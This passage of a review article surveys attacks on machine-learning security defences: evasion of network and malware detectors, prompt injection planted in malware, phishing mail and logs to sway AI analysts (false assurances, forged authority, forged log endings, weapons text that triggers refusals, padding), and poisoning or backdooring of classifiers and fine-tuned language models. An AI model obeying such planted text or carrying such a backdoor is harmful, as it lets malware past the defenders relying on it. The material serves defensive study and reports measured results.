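| Average gap (attacker chooses) | 25 s | 25 s | 12.5 s |
| Duration (follows) | 300 s | 300 s | 150 s |
| Total bytes (follows) | 1,300 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| Bytes per second (follows) | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Larger packets double the data rate but also double the total data sent, which might itself look suspicious. Shorter gaps between packets halve the time the connection stays open, and the purpose of the attack is to keep it open. At that pace, the attacker would have to send 25 packets to hold the server for the full 300 seconds. The detector may also use the number, size and timing of the server's replies, which the attacker can't set directly.

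The gaps between packets also have limits. *SoK* (2023), a review of realistic attacks on network detectors, considers a Slowloris flow with gaps of 20 to 30 seconds and a server that closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence. If the attacker changes the shortest and longest gaps to 22 and 28 seconds, the attack still works. Gaps of 18 and 32 seconds are possible but make the attack harmless, because the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives. A shortest gap of 26 seconds with a longest gap of 24 is impossible. All three changes might evade detection, so an experiment that only alters the model's input numbers could count them all as successful evasions.

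### Retraining and simpler detectors

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023, revised March 2026) describes several obstacles to evasion, including dependent features. An outsider usually doesn't know which features the detector uses. They also can't see its verdicts, because it reports only to the defenders. An attacker who had broken in far enough to read the verdicts could use trial and error to find a variant that evades detection, but elShehaby and Matrawy argue that this would no longer be a machine-learning problem.

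They identify three published attacks as the most practical, but find a weakness in each. The first adds random padding to packets without feedback, which can make the traffic easier to detect. The second infers what the detector is doing from side effects such as response times, but these also vary with network load. The third trains a substitute model, but assumes the attacker has half the target's training data.

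In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) take the threat from side effects more seriously. They treat silent, continuous observation as realistic and propose a defence that feeds the observer misleading signals. Such observation is probably more realistic for some signals than for others. Anyone can time a server's replies, but measuring its processor load would normally require access to the machine. Ennaji and colleagues agree that attacks built on a substitute model often fail on network traffic.

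Retraining may create another obstacle for attackers. elShehaby and Matrawy built three kinds of detector using a public dataset from 2018 and retrained them daily without adversarial examples. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each model as it was on the first day. Attacks that day greatly reduced the accuracy of all three. A day later, after one round of retraining, attacks that relied on the old gradients left accuracy above 90%, and it stayed stable the following day.

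The attacker in the network experiment did nothing to prepare for retraining. An attack built to fool many models, like the one in the Gmail study, might still work after a daily update. Retraining can also make a detector easier to evade, as McFadden and colleagues found with their hardened Android detectors. The network experiment therefore shows that old gradients can quickly become less useful, but it does not show that frequent retraining makes a detector robust.

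The detector's design also affects how easy it is to fool. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 neural network configurations with no added defence. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features from 12 to 123, and the activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. Networks with more layers were easier to fool. Networks with more features generally were too, because an attacker has more to adjust. But cutting the features from 30 to 12 made some networks more vulnerable, because each remaining feature had so much influence.

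The best design had one hidden layer, used 30 features and had the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. It detected unaltered attacks almost perfectly. When the attacker could change each numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded. More than 50% succeeded against networks that had four or five hidden layers and used all the features, even though these networks had received adversarial training.

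These figures probably overstate the small network's advantage. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's benefit to gradient masking. Where a neuron outputs zero, its slope is also zero, so the attack stalls, as it did on flat scores in the PDF experiments. An attacker making random changes doesn't need a slope. elShehaby and Matrawy consider random changes the most practical attack on network detectors and gradient attacks unlikely in practice, but the low success rates in this study are for gradient attacks only.

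### Evasion without gradients

Much of the sceptics' evidence is about gradients, which evasion doesn't require. The phishers who blurred logos were trying to evade a learned detector, and they at least managed to confuse it. Even adding harmless code at random got more than half of McFadden and colleagues' Android malware past the detector. In reply to the argument about gradients, Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Some malware contains text addressed to AI analysts, which takes little technical skill to write. The sceptics have a good case for dealing with blurred logos before gradient attacks, but their evidence gives no reason to think that learned detectors are hard to evade.

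The skill needed for evasion is also becoming easier to obtain. Outflank, a company that sells tools for authorised security testing, describes an experiment in *Training Specialist Models* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write malware that could get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial endpoint agent. Just over 8% of the model's attempts produced no alert, a higher rate than any of the much larger general-purpose models in the test achieved.

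*Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025), a talk on the same experiment, gives computing costs of $250 for the first stage of training and $1,100 for the second. *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports about $1,500 and three months of training. The two training runs took 69 hours, so the three months presumably cover the whole project.

Once trained, the model costs a fraction of a cent per attempt. If attempts succeeded independently 8% of the time, eight of them would give a $1 - 0.92^8 \approx 49\%$ chance of at least one success. Attempts by the same model probably fail for similar reasons, so the true figure may be lower, but Outflank found that eight attempts were substantially more reliable than one. The attacker still has to know which attempt works. They may be able to test privately on their own copy of a commercial product, but an outsider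 has no such access to the detector inside a company's network.

The experiment tested the complete product, so it avoids the objection that researchers attack only isolated models. But the result doesn't show whether the product's learned models or its hand-written rules failed. A program that starts without triggering an alert must also do its damage without triggering one. Avery wrote none of the malware and argues that someone could train a model to write it without knowing how to evade the product. Setting up the training and testing took considerable expertise, though not the kind needed to write evasive malware, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since.

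### Useless or unnecessary

Optimised evasion may be rare because it is useless against real defences, or because attackers don't need it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by observing what attackers do once simple tricks stop working. Attackers should take up optimised evasion if it was merely unnecessary, but move to something else, such as stolen passwords, if it is useless. The history of image spam fits the first prediction only loosely, because spammers turned to random noise, which was another simple trick.

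A more direct test would give skilled teams equal budgets to attack the same complete defence, some with simple tricks and others with optimisation, and count their working hours as well as their queries. For malware, the Outflank result suggests that optimisation is more likely unnecessary than useless, since an automated search did get working programs past a real product. For network detectors, optimisation is probably closer to useless, at least for an outsider who gets no feedback.

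Defenders could also examine attacks that their detectors confidently judged harmless but that were discovered another way, such as through an investigation after a break-in. Because they have the model, they can calculate which changes would have lowered its score most and compare these with the attacker's changes. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics might help, although they think only the attacker could settle a particular case for certain. An expert's guess might match the best change once or twice by chance, but a close match across hundreds of missed attacks would be strong evidence that someone was optimising against the model.

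## Malicious text aimed at language models that analyse threats

Since at least January 2025, some malware authors have put comments in their code assuring any AI reading it that the file is harmless. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so these comments can only affect a reader. Such text leaves much less doubt about intent than a blurred logo on a phishing page, where an expert can only guess whether the phisher was trying to fool a model.

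Putting malicious text in a file to manipulate a language model that analyses threats is a form of prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or a stock of harmless code, and only has to guess that a language model will read the file. It is harder to establish how often the attack works.

### How the attacker's words reach the model

Security teams can't keep an adversary's text away from an AI analyst, because that text is part of the evidence the analyst has to examine. A web server's log records text that the visitor controls, including the address requested, the browser's name and any username typed into the login form. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker can send a single request that both probes the server for a weakness and carries a message to the model that will later read the log. The server stores this message automatically,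 whereas an attacker who uses a web page or document has to plant the text and wait for the victim to retrieve it.

Suspicious files reach a model in a similar way. An automated scanner typically gives the model an instruction, such as "decide whether this file is dangerous", followed by the file's contents. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs something typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no such separation. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article about one attack on a language model, describes the lack of a dependable boundary between instructions and data as a weakness in the models' architecture.

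Developers train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, and the operator can mark where the evidence starts and ends. But the markers are also text, so an attacker can write fake ones.

### False instructions and false claims

The best-known kind of prompt injection tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype that contained such a command and shows that the command failed against some models.

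Many later examples give the model false information about the file. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a package in npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download code. The package posed as an add-on for a popular programming tool and contained a false assurance that the code had already been tested and found legitimate. Programmers had downloaded it almost 19,000 times by December 2025, though many of them presumably never scanned it with a language model. Phishers have tried the same thing. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained instructions, hidden from the recipient, for language models to classify it as benign.

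An attacker can also lie to the model about its own situation. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals passwords and browser data from Mac computers. The program contains 38 fake system messages reporting, among other things, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space and that earlier operations have failed. The attacker made them resemble the prompts that analysis software uses, apparently to get the model to stop the analysis. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea with high confidence, but does not report testing whether the messages work.

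### Using a model's refusals against it

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and often add a separate filter that blocks a response if the input or output looks dangerous. Attackers exploit this by planting text in their malware to set off a refusal. If the model never finishes its analysis, the attackers don't have to convince it that the malware is safe.

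The Hades packages of June 2026 used this method. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes 23 malicious package versions on PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm, beyond the 37 the company had already found. Some were altered versions of real software for biological research, and others had names meant to attract AI developers. The file that stole passwords and access keys began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that AI companies forbid their models to discuss. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes this material as text about nuclear and biological weapons. The security company StepSecurity also found that the same campaign included a direct order to report the package as clean, so the attackers weren't relying on refusals alone.

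ESET found a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The comment asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, and the script installed a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and takes it as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools.

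Cohen, a researcher at the software-security company JFrog, gave the same malicious npm file to several models, in some cases through more than one service. The file came from a campaign related to Hades and opened with text about classified weapons documents.

| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every way he tried, including as a coding agent | Blocked |
| Gemini | Through its programming interface | Blocked |
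| Gemini | As a chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Not broken down by service | Identified the malware |
| Qwen | On his own computer | Identified the malware |

Cohen watched the responses as they formed and saw the blocked models pointing out the suspicious code and the planted text before the filter replaced their answers with a refusal. Gemini's two results show that the same model can pass or fail depending on the filter around it.

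These results come from one file, and they may have changed since June because AI companies often adjust their filters. The weakness will probably last as long as companies want models to refuse some requests. Making a model more cautious also makes it easier for an attacker to stop it from analysing a file. The damage depends on how the scanner handles a refusal. If it treats "no answer" as "no problem found", the malware gets through.

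### Padding

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a file is too long, the scanner has to cut some of it, which may include the malicious part. Even if the whole file fits, the model may overlook a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless ones.

ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. Phishers also pad emails. IT Brew reports that the email security company Sublime Security found messages with large amounts of hidden dummy text that contained nothing resembling a command. Such padding is harder to recognise as an attack than an order to ignore instructions, because ordinary emails and programs also contain plenty of dull text.

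### What the attacks in the wild show

The broadest collection of cases comes from Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) analyses 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The samples belong to four families, and all contain natural-language text meant to influence an AI analyst.

The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment falsely telling language models that the script only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors. Some were much more advanced than FRUITSHELL. The copying shows that other attackers thought the comment was worth adding, though they may not have known whether it worked.

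In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. The comment costs almost nothing to add, so even a one-in-three chance looks attractive. But planted text can also give the malware away. Suppose that a scanner would catch a file without the text with probability $d$. Let $p$ be the chance that the text turns a catch into a miss, and $q$ the chance that it exposes a file that would otherwise have passed. Adding the text changes the attacker's chance of success by

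$$dp - (1-d)q.$$

With $p = 0.35$, from the Talos tests, and an assumed $q = 0.5$, the text raises the attacker's chance of evading the scanner by about 27 percentage points for crude malware that would otherwise be caught 90% of the time. For stealthy malware that would otherwise be caught only 20% of the time, it lowers that chance by 33 points. Planted text is therefore most useful for malware that the scanner would probably catch without it. If capable groups such as UAC-0099 use it too, they may expect few scanners to look for it, which would make $q$ small.

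Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this text, because it has to be plain enough for a model to read. That is true in principle, but defenders have to look for it. On 22 May 2026, someone uploaded the Mac malware with the 38 fake messages to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. A month later, none of the VirusTotal scanners that examine files without running them had flagged it.

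These cases are good evidence of intent, but none shows that planted text caused a named security product to miss malware. Cohen's test comes closest, but he used general-purpose models outside any security product. As with evasion, companies may not notice or report such failures, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that products are safe.

### Forged authority and forged structure in security logs

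Pandey and Bhujang measured the effect of planted text more systematically. They generated artificial security logs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify each log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They compared four kinds of planted text. The first was a direct command to ignore earlier instructions. The second was falsely attributed to an authority, such as the head of the security team. The third imitated the end of the log followed by a final verdict. The fourth was a command disguised as encoded data.

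The researchers tested each kind of text on each task at four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and they planted text only in the malicious ones. The planted text succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, recommended doing nothing, or wrote a summary that omitted or downplayed the attack.

With no defence, direct commands never changed a classification and succeeded in only 7% of summaries. Forged authority led the model to classify 68% of malicious entries as harmless. Forged structure worked on 17% of classifications but 96% of summaries. In these summaries, the model usually omitted the attack, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act, and it rarely called the entry harmless outright. Software that checks an AI analyst's output only for wrong verdicts would miss nearly all of these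 errors.

Pandey and Bhujang didn't report how the model performed on malicious entries with no planted text, so some of these failures could be ordinary mistakes. But such mistakes seem unlikely to explain much, because the disguised commands never succeeded in any task. This suggests that the model could recognise the attacks well enough when the planted text had no effect on it.

The simplest defence labelled each field of the log as untrusted data. The others kept these labels and also either filtered out suspicious phrases or restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. The attacks' average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted answers. But this average includes the disguised commands, which never succeeded even without a defence. A sensible attacker would use whichever kind of text works best, so the highest success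 rate for each task is more informative.

| Defence | Classification, best attack | Summary, best attack | Recommendation, best attack | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Labelled fields | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Labels and filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Labels and restricted answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

Restricting the answers gives the lowest average, but filtering does at least as well against the best attacks. The gap is small and may be chance, since most of these rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Either way, an attacker who chose well could still hide about a third of attacks from the summaries. Restricting the answers is a limited defence because it controls only what the model can write and doesn't affect how it interprets the log.

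The logs were artificial, and the researchers tested only one model. They also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but the real figure was zero. Results about older models had become badly misleading, and the same could now be true of results about GPT-4o mini.

### Newer models and large files

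Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) tested newer models. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and checks them for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of text, in several languages, saying to AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. They inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven models for a verdict. Cloudflare didn't name the models, three of which were leading models and four cheaper.

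With twenty notices, the detection rate of one leading model stayed at 67%, and the rates of the other two rose slightly. Of the four cheaper models, one fell from 90% to 67%, another fell by five points, and two improved. With 1,000 notices, all three leading models detected more than they had without any, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. Some of them also returned garbled text or refusals, which could stop an automated system from blocking the script.

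These results are more reassuring than those for GPT-4o mini, but the two experiments tested different things. Cloudflare used repeated claims of innocence in code and didn't try the forged authority or forged log structure that worked best for Pandey and Bhujang. Every script in Cloudflare's test was also malicious, so a model that flagged almost everything would have scored well.

File size mattered far more than the notices did.

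| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected with no notices | Detected with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Scripts over 3 MB account for about four-fifths of the missed attacks in the third column. Most of their content was ordinary library code that many legitimate programs also use. The researchers had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' context windows, so in some cases the model may never have received the malicious part. But Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code when the whole file fitted.

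The table also casts doubt on Cloudflare's conclusion that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The company based this on average detection, which was 53.3% for such files and 67.3% for scripts with no notices. The difference probably has more to do with the size of the files than with how subtle the notices were. A handful of notices makes up less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most large files anyway. Among scripts of similar size, 20 notices never changed detection by more than about seven points.

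An attacker facing the leading models of spring 2026 would therefore have done better to hide malicious code in a large library than to write messages to the model. Newer models have since come out and may handle long files better.

### When a person checks the answer

Security teams often keep a person in charge of the final decision. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about the use of language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Most described the model as a source of advice, and few described letting it handle a threat from start to finish. The researchers couldn't verify who wrote the posts, and people who discuss their work on Reddit may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that a person usually sees an AI analyst's wrong answer before anything irreversible happens.

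Whether that person corrects the error depends partly on what they see. If the AI analyst closes alerts it classifies as harmless, a manipulated verdict removes the alert from the queue and no one reviews it. Rechecking a sample of closed alerts helps only a little. If an AI analyst wrongly closes 100 real alerts in a year, and people recheck a random tenth of all closed alerts and catch 80% of the wrongly closed ones in that sample, they would recover about eight of the 100.

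Summaries pose a different problem, because a person does read them. A summary that leaves out an attack may still be accurate in everything it includes, so the reader has no reason to doubt it. To find the omission, they would have to read the original log, which the model was meant to spare them. The practitioners studied by Nath and colleagues already complained about how long it takes to verify a model's output.

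Psychologists have documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, among pilots and doctors. Security analysts are probably prone to it too, but we can't infer from those studies how often they would accept a manipulated summary. Pandey and Bhujang measured only the model's output, and so did Cloudflare. A useful experiment would give analysts the same alerts with an accurate AI summary, a manipulated one or none, and count the attacks they missed. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a manipulated summary is worse than no summary. Until someone measures this, a company shouldn't assume that human review makes up for a model that an attacker can manipulate.

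### Defences

Refusals are the easiest problem to fix. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to another scanner, an isolated test computer or a person. The same rule should cover garbled answers. Attackers can exploit this rule to create work for analysts by planting refusal triggers in harmless files, but that is usually a smaller problem than letting malware through.

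Fetterman and SentinelLABS both advise builders of AI analysts to treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction, but current models can't guarantee this separation. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, labelling every field as untrusted cut the success rate of forged-authority attacks on classification from 68% to 15%, but forged-structure attacks still worked on 75% of summaries.

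Where possible, removing the attacker's text before it reaches the model is more reliable. Cloudflare suggests deleting comments from code, which is safe because comments never run, and replacing variable names with neutral ones so that a harmless-sounding name can't mislead the model. Deleting comments would have removed the planted text from FRUITSHELL, the Hades packages and the GuardBreaker script. It wouldn't help with text that the program stores as data, or with logs, where the suspicious text may be the attack that the model is supposed to find.

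Designers can also limit how much depends on the model's verdict. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support a verdict of "harmless". They also recommend that it never advise doing nothing unless software can check the evidence for that advice. Both rules matter more if an AI analyst can act on its own conclusions.

The planted text is also evidence of malice, because honest programmers rarely need to assure a malware scanner that their code is safe. In Cloudflare's test, the models caught about 98% of scripts in which notices made up at least a quarter of the file. However, a rule that flags any text addressed to an AI would raise false alarms, because legitimate projects now include instructions for AI tools. Cloudflare therefore suggests comparing the claims in a file with what its code does.

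Conventional scanning remains valuable because planted text has no effect on it. Socket notes that signatures and rules about a program's behaviour still work on the Hades packages. The file Cohen tested ran code automatically on installation, even though its package supposedly contained only definitions for other programs to use. It also executed a large block of disguised text. A simple rule can catch either behaviour without a language model.

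But an attacker may be able to weaken both kinds of defence at once. Adding harmless code got malware past the Android classifiers that McFadden and colleagues tested, and large amounts of library code hid malicious scripts from Cloudflare's language models. A company that uses a learned classifier and an AI analyst together should test both on the same files padded in this way, because they may miss the same attacks.

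## Corrupting the data a defence learns from

Evasion and prompt injection leave the detector as it was. Poisoning changes the detector itself, because the attacker alters the data it learns from.

Defenders can't avoid this risk by training once on data they trust, because a detector without updates soon goes out of date, as McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors did. Updating a malware detector takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, including many obscure harmless ones, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Security companies get many of these files from services such as VirusTotal, which accepts files from anyone. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who build training sets commonly label a file malicious if roughly ten or more of VirusTotal's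 70 or so antivirus programs detect it. Attackers can contribute files to these services, and they can also contribute to the user reports that spam filters learn from and to the live traffic and sensor readings that network and factory detectors learn from.

An attacker can use this access to plant a backdoor. The detector then works normally except on files containing a trigger the attacker chose, which it classifies as harmless. If a detector learns what is normal, an attacker can slowly contaminate its training data until it accepts an attack as normal. An attacker can also mislabel training data, often to make the detector reject harmless files.

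### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues developed the first general method for planting backdoors in classifiers that work on extracted features. Their attacker can't choose the labels, because independent antivirus programs assign them. The attacker therefore adds a trigger to harmless files and uploads them, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to malware so that the classifier will label it harmless.

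The trigger is a set of feature values, such as a particular file size. To choose it, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the features:

$$\text{score}(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M.$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a constant and $\phi_j$ is how far feature $j$ pushes the verdict towards "malicious" (if positive) or "harmless" (if negative). Summing $|\phi_j|$ over many files shows which features matter most. The attacker can then pick values of these features that the training data barely links to either verdict, so that a few poisoned files can determine which verdict those values favour. A stealthier attacker picks a combination of values that already occurs in many harmless programs.

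The main test used 600,000 Windows files. The researchers poisoned 6,000 of them (1%) with a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. A classifier based on decision trees then detected less than 3% of malware that carried the trigger, although it had detected all of that malware before. With only 1,500 poisoned files, it still detected less than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network resisted small triggers better, but detected only 5% of malware with a trigger of 32 features.

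These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value. The tool that Severi and colleagues built to alter real programs could control only 17 features. With 1% poison, the tree-based classifier still detected 56% of malware with the trigger, or 83% with the stealthier method. About a third of the altered malware also stopped working properly. The 3% figure therefore overstates what this tool could do, but the attack remains serious because a backdoor works on many malware samples at once.

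### Drifting towards the attack

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. Suppose a website's traffic normally peaks at 100 requests a second, and the site fails at 180. Its detector keeps a baseline $B$, which starts at 100, and blocks traffic above a threshold $T$. Each night it moves the baseline a fifth of the way towards that day's peak, $x$, provided there was no alarm:

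$$B_{\text{new}} = B + 0.2\,(x - B), \qquad T = B + 30.$$

An attacker who sends enough traffic to reach 180 on the first day sets off the alarm. A patient attacker instead adds just enough each day to bring the peak to the threshold. Then $x - B$ is always 30, so the baseline and the threshold both rise by 6 every night.

| Day | Baseline | Threshold | Peak traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
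| 1 | 100 | 130 | 130 | No alarm |
| 2 | 106 | 136 | 136 | No alarm |
| 5 | 124 | 154 | 154 | No alarm |
| 9 | 148 | 178 | 178 | No alarm |
| 10 | 154 | 184 | 180 | No alarm, and the site fails |

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tried the same idea on a neural network that monitored data from a small water-treatment plant. Engineers would periodically retrain such a network on recent readings that had raised no alarm. The simulated attacker controlled one water-level sensor and knew everything about the detector. The simpler of two attack methods moved the fake readings from normal values towards those of the planned attack, in the largest steps the detector would accept.

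The researchers tried to hide seven attacks that falsify a tank's reported level so that the tank overflows or runs dry. When the network examined two readings at a time, the simple method hid all seven, using between one and 11 fake sequences for each. When it examined 30 at a time, the method hid six, using between five and 39. It failed to hide the seventh only because the researchers had halved the alarm threshold for that attack. At the usual threshold, one or two sequences were enough to hide it.

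Kravchik and colleagues nevertheless see some natural robustness in these detectors, because the attacker often had to supply more fake data than the original training set contained. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier paper on the same kind of detector, even suggested that detectors for physical systems resist poisoning better than malware or image classifiers do. The plant experiment used recorded data, so it does not show that an attacker could keep up such a deception in a running plant.

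Tampering or a careless export could also contaminate training data all at once, by putting recordings of attacks into an archive of supposedly normal data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 detectors on data from the same plant. The study added attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data and, in a separate test, added random noise to normal readings. The attack readings ruined some detectors and barely affected others, while the noise made little difference.

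| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reconstructs sequences (LSTM-AE) | 88.1 | 44.2 |
| Comparison with local density (LOF) | 87.6 | 66.0 |
| Angles between neighbouring readings (ABOD) | 87.4 | 67.4 |
| Distance to nearest readings (KNN) | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| Boundary around normal data (SVM) | 81.4 | 6.8 |
| Main patterns of variation (PCA) | 81.3 | 4.5 |
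| Random trees that isolate odd readings (IForest) | 73.3 | 0.0 |

Corrupting one per cent of the training data halved the neural network's score, from 88.1 to 44.0. The three detectors that lost most compare each new reading with its neighbours in the training data, so a single attack recorded there can make a similar one look familiar later. PCA summarises the whole dataset, so a few bad readings barely change the summary.

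The test probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random between training and test sets, so the contaminated training data could contain readings taken within seconds of the attack readings in the test. An attacker planning a new attack might not have such a close match. Still, a buyer who compared these detectors on clean data would have chosen one of the fragile ones.

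### False labels

An attacker who can choose the labels on training data needs very little of it. Early work by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. On a service like VirusTotal, antivirus programs assign the labels, so the attacker has to get them to assign the wrong one.

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets harmless Android apps labelled "malicious" by hiding tiny, well-known malicious files inside them. The files did nothing there, but about 20 antivirus programs flagged each app. The learned detectors ignored the folder that held the files, so the label was the only change in the data they learned from. In a training set of 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% reduced performance by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning 0.015%,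 or about six apps, could make a detector reject one chosen app. A dishonest company might use this against a competitor's app.

Yang and colleagues devised an attack that does not need an ignored folder. Antivirus signatures often depend on a few bytes, while learned detectors use properties of the whole file, so a small change to a file can reverse its antivirus label but leave its features almost the same. For each of 30 malicious and 30 harmless target programs, the researchers added 100 mislabelled near-copies to the training data. Eight kinds of detector then misjudged, on average, 92% of the unaltered targets. Each target's copies made up 0.06% of the training data, and the copies for all 60 made up 3.7%. With five copies per target, the success rate was 56%.

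Yang and colleagues labelled this training data with their own set of 13 antivirus programs. On the real VirusTotal, altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, far above the usual cut-off. Altered malware fell only from 52.4 detections to 29.4, so it would still get the right label. They therefore showed that an attacker can get false "malicious" labels on the real service, but not false "harmless" ones. They also had to assume that a company would collect the files and train on them.

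If an attacker could get malware labelled "harmless" in the training data, it would be very damaging. In an experiment in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), mislabelled malware amounting to 0.5% of the training data raised the evasion rate of altered malware from 26.1% to 92.8%. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) reports a smaller effect on ordinary malware, with detection falling from 94.7% to 86.0% when 2.85% of the data was poisoned. The same files did no harm when correctly labelled.

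Much of that fall seems to come from the threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79 after poisoning. False alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%, while the model ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. Malware mislabelled as harmless counts as a false alarm when it scores above the threshold, so a procedure that limits false alarms will presumably raise the threshold. A defender who noticed this could recover much of the lost detection by lowering it again.

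### Diluted poison

Engineers often adapt a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that mixing more clean examples into poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison's effect, although it seems natural to assume that this would weaken it.

Researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

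In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so training has no reason to connect the German with the name. Clean lists show the task without the name and separate the two. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples are added.

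The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The classifier misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. This rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4.

A security company that tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by adding the batch to its main data. But Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, using poison they made themselves, and did not test a malware classifier, AI analyst or other security product. In the German experiment, unrelated clean data did not produce the effect. Their result is also no reason to assume higher success rates for malware backdoors, because Severi and colleagues had already mixed their poison with clean files of the same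 kind.

### Testing the defences

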